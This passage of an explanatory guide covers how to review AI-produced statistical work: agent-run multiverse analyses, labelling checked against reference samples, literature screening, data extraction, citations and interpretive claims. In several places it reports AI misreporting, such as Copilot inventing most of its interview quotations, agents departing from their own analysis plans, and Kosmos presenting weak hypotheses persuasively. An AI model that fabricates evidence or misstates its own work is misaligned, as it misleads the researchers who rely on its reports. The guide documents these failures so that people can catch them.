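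Having the agents review each other's work in writing barely changed the spread either. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured in shares switched to dollars. They apparently copied the examples without working out which measure suited the question.

More precise instructions are a better way to reduce the spread. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, the new estimates clustered around that team's result. This shows that the team described its method well enough for others to follow, but the method could still be wrong.

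### Running every defensible analysis

When no single analysis is clearly best, an analyst can run all the reasonable ones, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. In the marriage example, an analyst might leave out people who never married or count them as not yet married, use average rents or the rents of new tenants, adjust for education or not, and start the data in 1980, 1985 or 1990. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 analyses. If housing costs matter in all 24, the result doesn't depend on any one of these choices. If they matter only in the 12 that leave education out, the reviewer can focus on whether to adjust for education.

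In the finance study, Gao and Xiao did this on a large scale, using agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For the median paper, one agent found 26 choices with 215 options between them. Another agent rated the options, excluded the invalid ones, and selected the four to eight choices that seemed to matter most. It also had to settle on the statistical test before any agent saw the alternative results. This produced 192 analyses for the median paper and 62,409 in total.

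On average, 68% of a paper's analyses gave an effect in the published direction, and 25% did so with a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no analysis met both criteria. In about one paper in six, changing a single choice could reduce the share of analyses in which the claim held from at least half to at most a tenth.

The 25% depends partly on whether the agents could reproduce the original estimates, so it isn't the probability that a typical finance paper is right. The agents reproduced only 42% of those estimates, often because they had to rebuild the data from scratch. The 25% breaks down into 41% for the papers they reproduced and 14% for the others. A true effect can also lose significance when an alternative analysis adds noise or measures something slightly different. Gao and Xiao write that no study is likely to hold up in every defensible analysis, and that requiring this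 would encourage authors to report only the checks they pass.

The share also depends on a judgment about which analyses are defensible. Suppose high rents keep people living with their parents and studying for longer. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect that the demographer wants to measure. But if education changed for reasons unrelated to rents, leaving it out would attribute to rents an effect they didn't have. The 24 results can't show which of these is true.

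AI agents also disagree about such judgments. When a model from another company repeated the assessment of the ten management-journal papers, it gave the same rating to only 66% of the options that both models had listed and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For one paper, the share of analyses that supported the conclusion was 10% in the original assessment and 46% in the repeat, because the second model did not list adjusting for a pre-treatment trend as an option. For another paper, the share was zero or 38%, depending on which significance test the model chose.

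A high share of favourable results can also be misleading, because one failed check, such as finding an "effect" before the treatment happened, can outweigh dozens of them. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an effect before the treatment, so they were probably picking up some other difference between the groups.

In other cases the exercise makes a paper more convincing. For one of the ten papers, all 216 analyses gave an effect in the published direction, although the agents judged that a defensible estimate was about half the published size. This is more informative than the usual assurance that results are robust. Five of the ten papers contained a specific assurance that their own data did not support. An AI-written report may contain one too, and the reviewer can label it a computation and ask to see the runs.

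According to Gao and Xiao, the agents' work on each of the ten papers cost between $28 and $96 and took a median of about three hours. Reviewers who can't spend that can change one choice at a time, starting with those the report doesn't mention. In the finance study, authors had not discussed 42% of the choices the agents considered most threatening to the papers' claims.

### When an AI system does the whole analysis

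Ifargan and colleagues described an early test of full automation in NEJM AI, using a system called data-to-paper. The system turned an annotated dataset into a complete research paper and recorded where each number came from. For simple research goals, about 80 to 90% of the papers it wrote without human help had no major errors. As the goals became more complex, people had to step in to keep the results accurate.

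That system used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models can handle much harder analyses, but their work still needs checking. In the 2026 finance study, the agents reproduced 15 of 18 estimates when they could find the original authors' data or code, and 113 of 287 when they could not. Some failures were not the agents' errors, since databases change over time and some published numbers may be wrong.

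In the same study, other agents audited the AI-written analysis code, and in the first round they found critical errors in the code for 49 of the 324 papers and serious ones for 186. The agents fixed all the critical errors that the audits had found, but 69 papers had an unresolved serious problem at the end, and nobody knows how many errors the audits missed.

A well-run analysis can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. The agents had to plan each test, run it and decide whether the claim held up. In the human teams' tests, 20 claims had met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 had not, so guessing would be right about half the time.

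| Model | Score for running the analysis | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 out of 100 | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| o3 | 95 out of 100 | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | 80 out of 100 | 24 of 39 (62%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 out of 100 | 19 of 39 (49%) |

Even the best result has a 95% interval of about 62 to 87%, and all four models are now old. The more lasting lesson is that agents could score high on execution and still reach many wrong verdicts. Some errors began when an agent translated the original code into Python. The translated code ran more reliably but sometimes produced different numbers, and the agent based its conclusion on them. Nguyen and colleagues also note that agents departed from their own plans, so a reviewer should compare the finished analysis with the plan.

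Reviewing would be easier if every claim in a report came with the calculation behind it. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to record these links as it works. The system automatically tracks which variables each calculation uses. The model must attach each factual statement to a value that exists in the program, and list the earlier statements that each conclusion relies on. A reviewer can then trace any sentence in the answer back to the raw data and distinguish calculation from interpretation.

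To test this, Jin and colleagues split the answers of several systems into single claims and measured how many were supported by the evidence each system provided. VeriGraph supported 88% of its claims, leaving about one in eight without support, while the best ordinary agent, which used GPT-5.4, supported 79%. VeriGraph's answers scored about as well overall as those of the best of the much larger models, so keeping the record doesn't seem to have made them worse.

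The software checks only that a statement is attached to a real value, not that the statement describes the value correctly or that the calculation was the right one. In the mouse study, a reviewer could trace the claim that the drug works to a p-value, and the p-value to all 6,000 rows of data, without finding anything wrong. The record would make it quicker to discover that the rows are cells, but the reviewer would still have to know that the laboratory had treated mice.

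## Checking labels, extracted data and citations by sampling

AI systems now also do much of the work of producing data for statistical analysis. They label thousands of texts, decide which papers belong in a literature review, copy numbers from articles, and attach sources to sentences. A person can check most of these outputs in a few minutes each, but checking them all would take about as long as doing the work by hand. A reviewer can instead check a sample and use it to judge the rest.

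Suppose the marriage survey also asked 10,000 unmarried people to explain in their own words why they had not married. An AI system labels an answer positive if it gives housing costs as a reason and negative otherwise. It labels 30% of the answers positive. The demographer needs to know whether 30% is about right, and whether the labels are accurate enough to compare regions.

### Building a reference sample

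The demographer can build a reference sample and test the AI against it in five steps:

1. Write coding rules that define a positive answer and settle the hard cases.
2. Have two people try the rules on a small batch of answers, and revise the rules where they disagree.
3. Draw a new random sample. Both people label it independently, without seeing each other's labels or the AI's.
4. Measure how often the two people agree, then have them settle their disagreements.
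5. Compare the AI's labels with the agreed ones, separately for each group that the analysis will compare.

People who see the AI's label first may accept it in doubtful cases, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. The sample in step 3 has to be new because the team has already adjusted the rules, and perhaps the AI's instructions, to fit the first batch.

Labelling rules need to cover hard cases. An answer such as "we still live with my parents" may be about rents or about a sick father, and without a rule for it, two careful people could easily label it differently. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, using the same written instructions. On one study, the three researchers'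 agreement with each other was only about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to about 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, though they relabelled the same texts, so familiarity may explain part of the rise. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers under the new, longer instructions, but two small older models did worse.

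Across the 14 studies, nearly all the models agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on texts that had also divided the authors. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest running several models while the rules are still in draft, and having people read the texts on which the models disagree. This is an efficient way to find gaps in the rules. But those texts are harder than average, so the AI's accuracy on them can't be used to estimate its accuracy on all 10,000.

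Some answers stay ambiguous under any rules. If 20% are clearly positive, 70% are clearly negative and 10% could reasonably be labeled either way, the demographer can report that 20 to 30% are positive.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and the prompt, because companies may change their online models without notice. It also notes that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project.

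### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label texts at random will agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides a real example. A researcher and a team of four assistants separately screened 1,131 records for a review of what people's gaze communicates, reading each paper's title and abstract to decide whether to keep it for a full reading. The counts in the table follow from the totals in the paper.

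| | Team keeps | Team excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher keeps | 339 | 138 | 477 |
| Researcher excludes | 170 | 484 | 654 |
| Total | 509 | 622 | 1,131 |

The researcher and the team agreed on 339 + 484 = 823 records, or 72.8%. The researcher kept 42.2% of the records and the team kept 45.0%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would keep a record 0.422 × 0.450 = 19.0% of the time and both would exclude it 0.578 × 0.550 = 31.8% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50.8%, and

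κ = (0.728 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) ≈ 0.45.

That is only moderate agreement, and it affects what to expect of an AI system. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the researcher on 71.2% of the records and with the team on 74.0%, about as well as the researcher and the team agreed with each other.

Kappa is harder to interpret when one label is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 texts. Both mark the same 10 as positive, each marks 20 that the other doesn't, and both mark the remaining 950 as negative. They agree on 96% of the texts, but chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) prefer Gwet's AC1 for such data. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.96 for the same texts. Both calculations are correct. The two people agree on nearly all the negatives, but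 on only 10 of the 50 texts that either marked positive. Publishing all four counts (10, 20, 20 and 950) lets readers see both.

### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Suppose an AI system reads the notes of 2,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug, and labels whether each patient had a rash. In each group, 200 of the 1,000 patients had one. The AI finds all 200 in the untreated group but misses 50 in the treated group, perhaps because their doctors used a different word for it. It labels 97.5% of patients correctly, but the rash rate calculated from its labels is 20% without the drug and 15% with it (p ≈ 0.003), so the drug falsely appears to prevent rashes.

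Overall accuracy can't reveal this problem, because the problem depends on where the errors fall. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a similar drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller that was 93.6% accurate but missed more cases in the treated group reduced the estimate to 0.37. Another that was 93.8% accurate but missed more cases in the untreated group raised it to 1.43. A third was only 85% accurate but made random errors, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true effect than the other two.

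Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils. The effect was 0.44 when people scored the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight AI models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not come closest to the original effect.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with at least five prompts for each task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of AI labels. A hypothesis might be, for instance, that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion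 as wrong if the AI labels produced a significant difference where the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels produced, or reversed its direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best model tested, found a difference in 26% of the cases where none existed. Where there was a real difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and got its direction wrong 4% of the time.

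The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. It is easy to do on purpose, since for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A reviewer should ask which combinations the researcher tried, and prefer studies that fixed the choice in advance or reported every combination they tried.

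Errors were most common near the significance threshold, so the 31% partly reflects small shifts across it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rate is probably lower for the best current ones. But ambiguous texts can't explain the result, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts that human labellers had disagreed on. A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other, as in the political science studies, and still make most of its errors in one of the groups the analysis compares.

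### Correcting an estimate with the reference sample

A random reference sample can also correct the AI's result. Suppose two people label 500 of the 10,000 survey answers and agree that 25% are positive. The AI labelled 31% of the same 500 positive. It wrongly marked 8% of them as positive and wrongly marked 2% as negative, so it overstated the share by six percentage points. The demographer subtracts those six points from the AI's figure for all 10,000 answers:

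30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%.

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method gives valid intervals without assumptions about how the AI works, but it needs a random sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds the condition that the AI's predictions must not depend on that sample. A team that used the 500 answers to improve its prompt would break that condition.

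To find the margin of error, take the human label minus the AI's label for each of the 500 answers, counting positive as 1 and negative as 0. The result is −1 for the 8% that are false positives, +1 for the 2% that are false negatives, and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.06 and the variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The 95% margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.0964/500) ≈ 2.7 percentage points.

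The margin grows to about 2.9 points if the 10,000 people are themselves a sample from a larger population. The 500 human labels alone would give 25%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/500) ≈ 3.8 points. To reduce that to 2.7 points without the AI, people would have to label about 970 answers in total. So the 10,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 470 more human labels would.

In this example, the correction makes the estimate worse if the AI and the people disagree on more than about 19% of the answers, because the differences then have a higher variance than the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the AI's labels a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it uses the full correction. The best weight here is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 24.3% with a margin of about 2.5 points.

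The demographer may also want to use the labels in a regression, for instance to find out whether people in expensive regions mention housing more often. *Design-based supervised learning*, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), corrects each label instead of the average. In a simplified form, the corrected label is

AI label + (human label − AI label) / π,

where π is the probability that the answer was in the reference sample. For answers outside the sample, the AI label stays as it is. Here π is 500/10,000, or 1/20, so each difference counts 20 times. A false positive in the sample gets a corrected label of 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, which makes no sense for one answer but works on average. The AI marked 3,000 answers positive, and the sample contains 40 false positives and 10 false negatives. The corrected labels add up to 3,000 + 20 × (10 − 40) = 2,400,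 or 24% of 10,000, as before.

The demographer can sample difficult answers at a higher rate, as long as every answer has a known probability of selection, π, above zero. Weighting each sampled answer by 1/π then corrects for the unequal sampling rates.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) covers the common case where an expert has time to settle only some of them. Its method applies the correction twice, using the expert's labels to correct the ordinary human labels and the ordinary human labels to correct the AI's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the ordinary labels contained useful information.

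In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction reduced false positives to about the usual 5%, but it also caused many more real effects to be missed. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions overall than any method that included AI labels. One likely reason is that many of the AI labels were too poor to help. Before paying for 10,000 AI labels, a researcher can use a small reference sample to find out whether they are good enough to improve on the results from human labels alone.

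Neither method corrects individual labels. The demographer can report 24% with confidence but still doesn't know which of the 3,000 positive answers are wrong.

### Screening literature

In a literature review, every missed study matters. If the AI wrongly includes a study, somebody will probably notice when reading it in full, but a study it wrongly excludes disappears from the review. The figure to watch is therefore *recall*, the share of relevant studies that the AI keeps.

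Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 records, keeps 200 and excludes 9,800. A reviewer checks 300 of the exclusions at random and finds no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the exclusions could still be wrong, which is about 98 studies. If 100 of the 200 kept records are relevant, recall could be as low as 100/198, or about 51%.

The chance of finding a wrongly excluded study rises slowly as the reviewer checks more exclusions. If the AI wrongly excluded five studies and the reviewer checks a share f of the exclusions, the probability of finding none of the five is (1 − f)⁵. To bring that below 5%, the reviewer has to check about 45% of the exclusions, or 4,400 records. The researcher in the gaze study took just over a minute per record, so this would take about 76 hours.

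Seeding is often more efficient. The reviewer mixes in studies already known to be relevant, say 60 from earlier reviews, without telling the AI. If the AI keeps all 60, its recall is probably at least 95%. With 100 relevant studies among the kept records, it has then probably missed at most about five, rather than 98. But the seeded studies must be typical of the relevant studies the reviewer doesn't know about. Well-known papers with clear abstracts are easier to recognise, so the reviewer should include some obscure ones.

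A reviewer can also look where mistakes are most likely. If the AI scores each record instead of answering yes or no, the reviewer can read the exclusions just below the cut-off. Suppose the reviewer reads 800 of these and finds 12 relevant studies. To judge how many remain, the reviewer still needs a random sample of the other 9,000 exclusions. Even if a sample of 300 contained no relevant studies, there could be up to about 90 among the 9,000.

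Another option is to have two screeners work independently and keep every record that either of them keeps. Figalová and colleagues identified 316 eligible papers by reading the full texts. They then counted how many of them each screener had kept:

| Screeners | Eligible papers kept | Records to read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 82.9% | 477 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 82.6% | 493 |
| Researcher and assistants | 98.1% | 647 |
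| Researcher and GPT-5.4 | 97.2% | 648 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 548 |

These percentages are probably too high, because nobody read the full text of the 209 records that both human screeners and the first two AI runs had excluded. But the percentages still suggest that an AI system can be nearly as useful as a second human screener. The second run of the same model added much less, although the two runs gave different answers on 94 records.

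The overlap between two screeners can also indicate how many studies both missed. The researcher kept 212 of the 260 eligible papers that the assistants kept, or 81.5%, and another 50 that the assistants missed. If the researcher caught the same share of all the eligible papers the assistants missed, the assistants missed about 61, and the researcher missed about 11 of those too. The AI runs found six of these 11, and there may be others among the unread records.

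This calculation assumes that the two screeners miss papers independently. The two GPT-5.4 runs both found 247 papers, and each found some that the other missed (14 and 15). From these counts, the calculation estimates that fewer than one paper was missed by both runs, but at least 40 were. Agreement between two runs of one model is very weak evidence that they have found every relevant paper.

Reported recall varies widely. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports 96.7% recall for otto-SR, a system for medical reviews, compared with 81.7% for people. Huotala and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on records from 24 software engineering reviews. The models' recall was between 33% and 48%, so they missed more than half of the relevant papers.

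The same models were 82 to 85% accurate, but only 21% of the papers were relevant, so excluding every paper would have been 79% accurate. The newer models also missed an average of 59% of the relevant papers, compared with 49% for seven older models, apparently because the newer ones excluded papers more strictly.

Part of the gap between these results may come from differences between the reviews. Medical reviews tend to have precise criteria, while some of the software engineering criteria, such as where a paper appeared, can't be judged from an abstract. In the full software engineering benchmark, the share of relevant papers that models missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. The set-up may matter too. In the gaze study, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 82.6% when it received about 100 records at a time and 66.8% when it received them all at once. Recall in someone else's review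 is therefore a poor guide, and a team should test the AI on its own topic with the set-up it plans to use.

### Extracting data from papers

After screening, somebody has to copy facts from each paper into a table, such as the number of patients, the treatment and the size of the effect. These outputs have a ground truth in the paper, but some are much harder to extract than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, on 22 fields from each of 91 articles:

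| Type of field | Exact matches with the experts |
|---|---|
| Simple categories | 89 to 93% |
| Text of medium difficulty | 47 to 63% |
| Fields that need clinical judgment or several parts of the paper | 3 to 16% |

Exact matching can mark a correct value wrong if its format differs. This is largely why all four models scored zero on one field. The lowest scores therefore overstate how often the models misread a paper.

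The otto-SR study reports 93.1% accuracy for AI data extraction, compared with 79.7% for people. People who did not know where each value came from judged the disputed values. This is fairer than treating the original reviewers' table as correct, because human extraction evidently contains errors too.

A high score may also come from easy fields. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a study that reported 100% accuracy. The system had filled in seven fields, such as theme, place and a short summary. A reader could get all seven from the abstract, and none was a number such as an effect size.

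A reviewer should sample each field separately. Checking every field in ten articles gives only ten values per field, too few to show that a particular field is reliable. It is better to check 100 effect sizes, because the conclusion depends on them, and fewer countries or years. If the effect sizes from twelve studies go into a combined estimate, the reviewer should check them all, since one misplaced decimal point could change the result.

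An extracted number can match the paper and still be the wrong number for the table. Du, in *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, recommends writing out what each number means before extracting it: which patients, compared with what, for which outcome, at what time, and what kind of effect. In Du's field, improvement during a treatment differs from recovery after it stops, but both could end up in a column headed "improvement".

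### Checking citations

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the sentence. The first failure is much easier to check. A program can look up every reference in a library database, so sampling is unnecessary. It should compare the title, authors, year and journal, because an invented reference may combine real authors with a made-up title, or carry the identifier of a different paper. Databases have gaps, so a person should search for a missing source before calling it invented.

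To check whether a source supports a sentence that cites it, a reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage. Each pair of sentence and source needs a separate check, because the same paper may support one sentence and not the next. The reader can label each pair as supported, overstated, not addressed or contradicted. As with any other labels, the reader needs written rules for applying them, and a second reader should label some of the pairs independently.

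Overstatement is the easiest of these to miss, because the source is about the right subject and often contains the right number. Du's examples include reporting an association as a cause and treating the absence of reported harm as proof of safety. For each major finding, Du writes down what the evidence shows, the strongest claim it supports, and a claim it does not support. A reader can do the same before rereading the AI's sentence.

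Suppose a literature summary contains 400 such pairs, and all the sources exist. A reader checks 50 pairs at random and finds that four sources do not support their sentences. The failure rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 19%, so between roughly 13 and 75 of the 400 citations may be faulty. At the observed rate, correcting those four would leave about 28 faulty citations among the 350 unchecked pairs. The statistical correction for labels can't help here, because each sentence makes its own claim and there is no average to adjust. If the reader decides that this many faulty citations is unacceptable, somebody must check the rest, starting with those that the main conclusions depend on.

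Reviewers need separate failure rates for invented sources and for sentences that the cited source doesn't support. Neither rate measures how many statements are true. For example, the accuracy figure for literature statements in the Kosmos evaluation doesn't measure citation quality, because a true statement can cite a source that doesn't support it.

Two sources can also support the same sentence without being independent evidence for it. Du's team found a paper that seemed to confirm an earlier result but reused an earlier public dataset. Counting it as a second study would have made the finding look better established than it was. To catch this, Du keeps a list of which patients and datasets each paper used.

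## Reviewing interpretations that have no answer key

After checking the numbers, labels and citations in a report, a reviewer still has the interpretive claims to review, such as the claim that couples in the marriage survey married later because they could not afford a home. A reference sample can't supply ground truth for this claim, because careful people may disagree about it for good reasons.

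Several explanations can fit the same evidence, as rising rents and growing universities both do in the marriage example. Experts may not agree on which is right. In the red-card study, 29 teams with the same data disagreed on a much narrower question.

A wrong explanation can read as well as a right one. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every factual check succeeds. But its main causal judgment only repeats another historian's view, and the report doesn't address the evidence against that view in the original documents. A reviewer who checked only facts and citations would find nothing wrong.

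### Claims that become testable once restated

Some interpretive claims seem uncheckable only because of how they are worded. Suppose the country in the marriage example allocates some subsidised flats by lottery. The winners are chosen at random, so they should otherwise be similar to the losers. If couples put off marriage because they can't afford a home, the winners should marry sooner than the losers. If they put it off because they study for longer, winning should make little difference.

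Suppose that 400 of 1,000 winners marry within three years, compared with 300 of 1,000 losers. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7/1,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

The ten-point gap is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The demographer could then report that the cost of housing delays marriage among couples who enter the lottery.

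The lottery would not show that housing costs caused most of the rise since 1980, because couples who enter a lottery today may differ from couples in 1990. That claim remains unsettled, although old housing records might one day help. More data won't settle a claim such as "later marriage has made people freer" until people agree on what "freer" means, so the report should present it as an opinion.

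### A procedure for interpretive claims

A reviewer can take each interpretive claim through five steps:

1. Look at the results and write down what they seem to show, before reading the AI's conclusion.
2. Trace the claim to the evidence for it.
3. Write down the strongest rival explanation.
4. Ask what result would have changed the conclusion.
5. Restate whatever can be tested as a prediction or a comparison with chance.

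The reviewer has to write their own note before reading the AI's explanation, because a well-written explanation makes it harder to think of others. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, asked four experts to rate labels that AI models had given to interview passages. The models' explanations of why they had selected each passage got the highest average rating of all eight criteria, but the experts noticed that a strong justification sometimes hid a weak label. The reviewer's note can be two or three lines long and doesn't have to be right. If it differs from the AI's conclusion, the reviewer knows where to look more closely.

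When the reviewer traces the claim about housing back to its evidence, they find a table of rents and marriage ages by region. The table shows where people married later but not why. Sometimes a claim is based on another interpretation in the same report, which then needs its own evidence.

The rival explanation should be one that a knowledgeable opponent would defend. "It might be a coincidence" is too easy to dismiss, whereas the growth of universities would take some work to rule out. An AI system can suggest rivals, but the model that wrote the report may omit the same ones again.

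For the fourth step, suppose that marriage ages had risen most where rents stayed flat. The system might have written that young people moved there to save for a home and put off marrying while they saved. If housing costs can explain either pattern, the pattern is not evidence that housing costs were the cause. A reviewer can test for this by giving the system the results with the regions swapped. If it still attributes the change to housing costs with the same confidence, its explanation probably didn't come from the data.

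If nobody can test a claim yet, the report can include it with more careful wording: "The rise was largest where rents grew fastest. This fits an effect of housing costs, but longer education could produce the same pattern." Jing proposes that readers of a published interpretation should be able to return to the original materials, tell facts from inferences, see what would count as failure, follow any revisions, and find the person responsible for it. Jing acknowledges that these conditions don't make an interpretation true, but they make mistakes easier to find and correct. For AI-written work, the last condition means that a named person has to answer objections.

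### The audit of Kosmos in radiation biology

The fifth step is the one that can overturn a conclusion, as an audit of Kosmos shows. Kosmos's own developer found that only 58% of the system's synthesis statements were accurate. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three hypotheses Kosmos had proposed from public radiation datasets. They rebuilt the analysis behind each hypothesis, then repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos had named. These random runs form a *null model*, which shows what results to expect if the named genes are not special.

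| Hypothesis | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| OGT predicts how far radiation turns one group of genes down | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns another group up | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
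| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | C-index of 0.613 | 1.66% | Plausible but uncertain |
| The same twelve genes | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% | |

The first hypothesis concerns p53, a protein that switches on other genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos proposed that a cell line's capacity to respond to DNA damage before radiation predicts the strength of its p53 response afterwards. Nusrat and Nusrat measured that capacity as the average activity of five genes that Kosmos had specified. In the four cell lines with complete data, the correlation between this average and the p53 response was weakly negative. About three-quarters of 10,000 random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

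Four cell lines could hardly have supported the claim anyway. The audit used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the lines rank. Four lines have 24 possible orders, and 18 of them give a correlation of at least 0.4 in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce such a result 75% of the time. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance 8% of the time, because two of the 24 orders give one. Four lines can't show that the hypothesis is false either, so "unsupported" would be a fairer verdict. Anyone who had asked what result would change the conclusion could have found this out before analysing the data.

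The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before radiation would predict how 16 breast cancer cell lines responded to it. OGT did no better than many random genes. CDO1 predicted the response better than all but 0.39% of the random genes, and Nusrat and Nusrat count it as the one well-supported discovery.

That success is less certain than it looks. Of the roughly 20,000 human genes, 0.39% is about 78. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching these data for strong correlations, the gene would rank near the top whether or not it has anything to do with radiation. Kosmos also drew on the literature about metabolism and stress, which may have guided its choice. But the audit used the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos, so it can't rule out a chance correlation. Nusrat and Nusrat note that a better test would use independent data. Even that would show only an association, and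 a laboratory would have to change the activity of CDO1 to find out whether it affects the response.

For the third hypothesis, Kosmos combined twelve genes into a score to predict whose prostate cancer returns after treatment. The *c-index* is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first. Guessing would give 0.5, and the score achieved 0.613 in 248 patients, better than all but 1.66% of 5,000 random sets of twelve genes. The *hazard ratio* was 2.46, meaning that each additional point on the score was associated with about two and a half times the risk of relapse at any given time. Its ordinary p-value was 0.007, but 37% of the random sets had an effect at least as large.

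The ordinary p-value is misleading because it compares the twelve genes with a score that has no connection to relapse. Many genes are probably more active in fast-growing tumours, so a random set often carries some information about relapse. The stronger rival explanation is that almost any twelve genes would predict relapse about as well, and only the comparison with random sets tests it.

The two measures may conflict partly because a hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. If a score barely varies between patients, one point is a large difference, and chance can produce a large ratio. Nusrat and Nusrat do not describe adjusting for this. The c-index depends only on how the score ranks patients, so it is probably the better guide here.

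Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the audit shows that readers can infer little about whether a hypothesis is correct from the writing. Kosmos presented the p53 hypothesis as an interesting discovery, and Nusrat and Nusrat think Kosmos probably used known biology to make the link sound convincing.

A demographer could build a similar null model for rents, using other things that have grown at different rates in different regions since 1980, such as car ownership, restaurant prices and the number of dentists. If hundreds of these predict the rise in marriage age as well as rents do, the correlation with rents is poor evidence that rents caused the rise.

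### Themes from interviews

Interview analyses are harder to review because the interpretation is often the main result. In *thematic analysis*, a researcher attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of text and groups the codes into themes. Suppose the demographer interviews 40 unmarried people and an AI system reports the theme "waiting for a stable life". The demographer can't use any null model to check whether this theme is the right way to understand what they said.

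Some parts of the report are still easy to check with a program. It can search the transcripts for every quotation, so reviewers don't need to sample, and it can count how many of the 40 people are quoted under each theme. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, show why both checks matter. In September 2024 they gave Microsoft's Copilot five datasets that researchers had already analysed and published. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotations did not exist in the data. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages.

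On average, 15% of the quotations in the published papers were also missing from the data. Some of these quotations may be genuine, because one of the five datasets contained only 15 of the original 54 interviews.

Copilot's results depended heavily on how the team used it. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, reanalysed one of the five datasets, a set of interviews with parents and with professionals who support them. The team had given Copilot all the material at once and told it to do the whole analysis. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and separated coding from the search for themes. Copilot had found no themes for the professionals, but GPT-4o found six with this procedure. De Paoli then looked for 21 of the new quotations in the transcripts and found them all.

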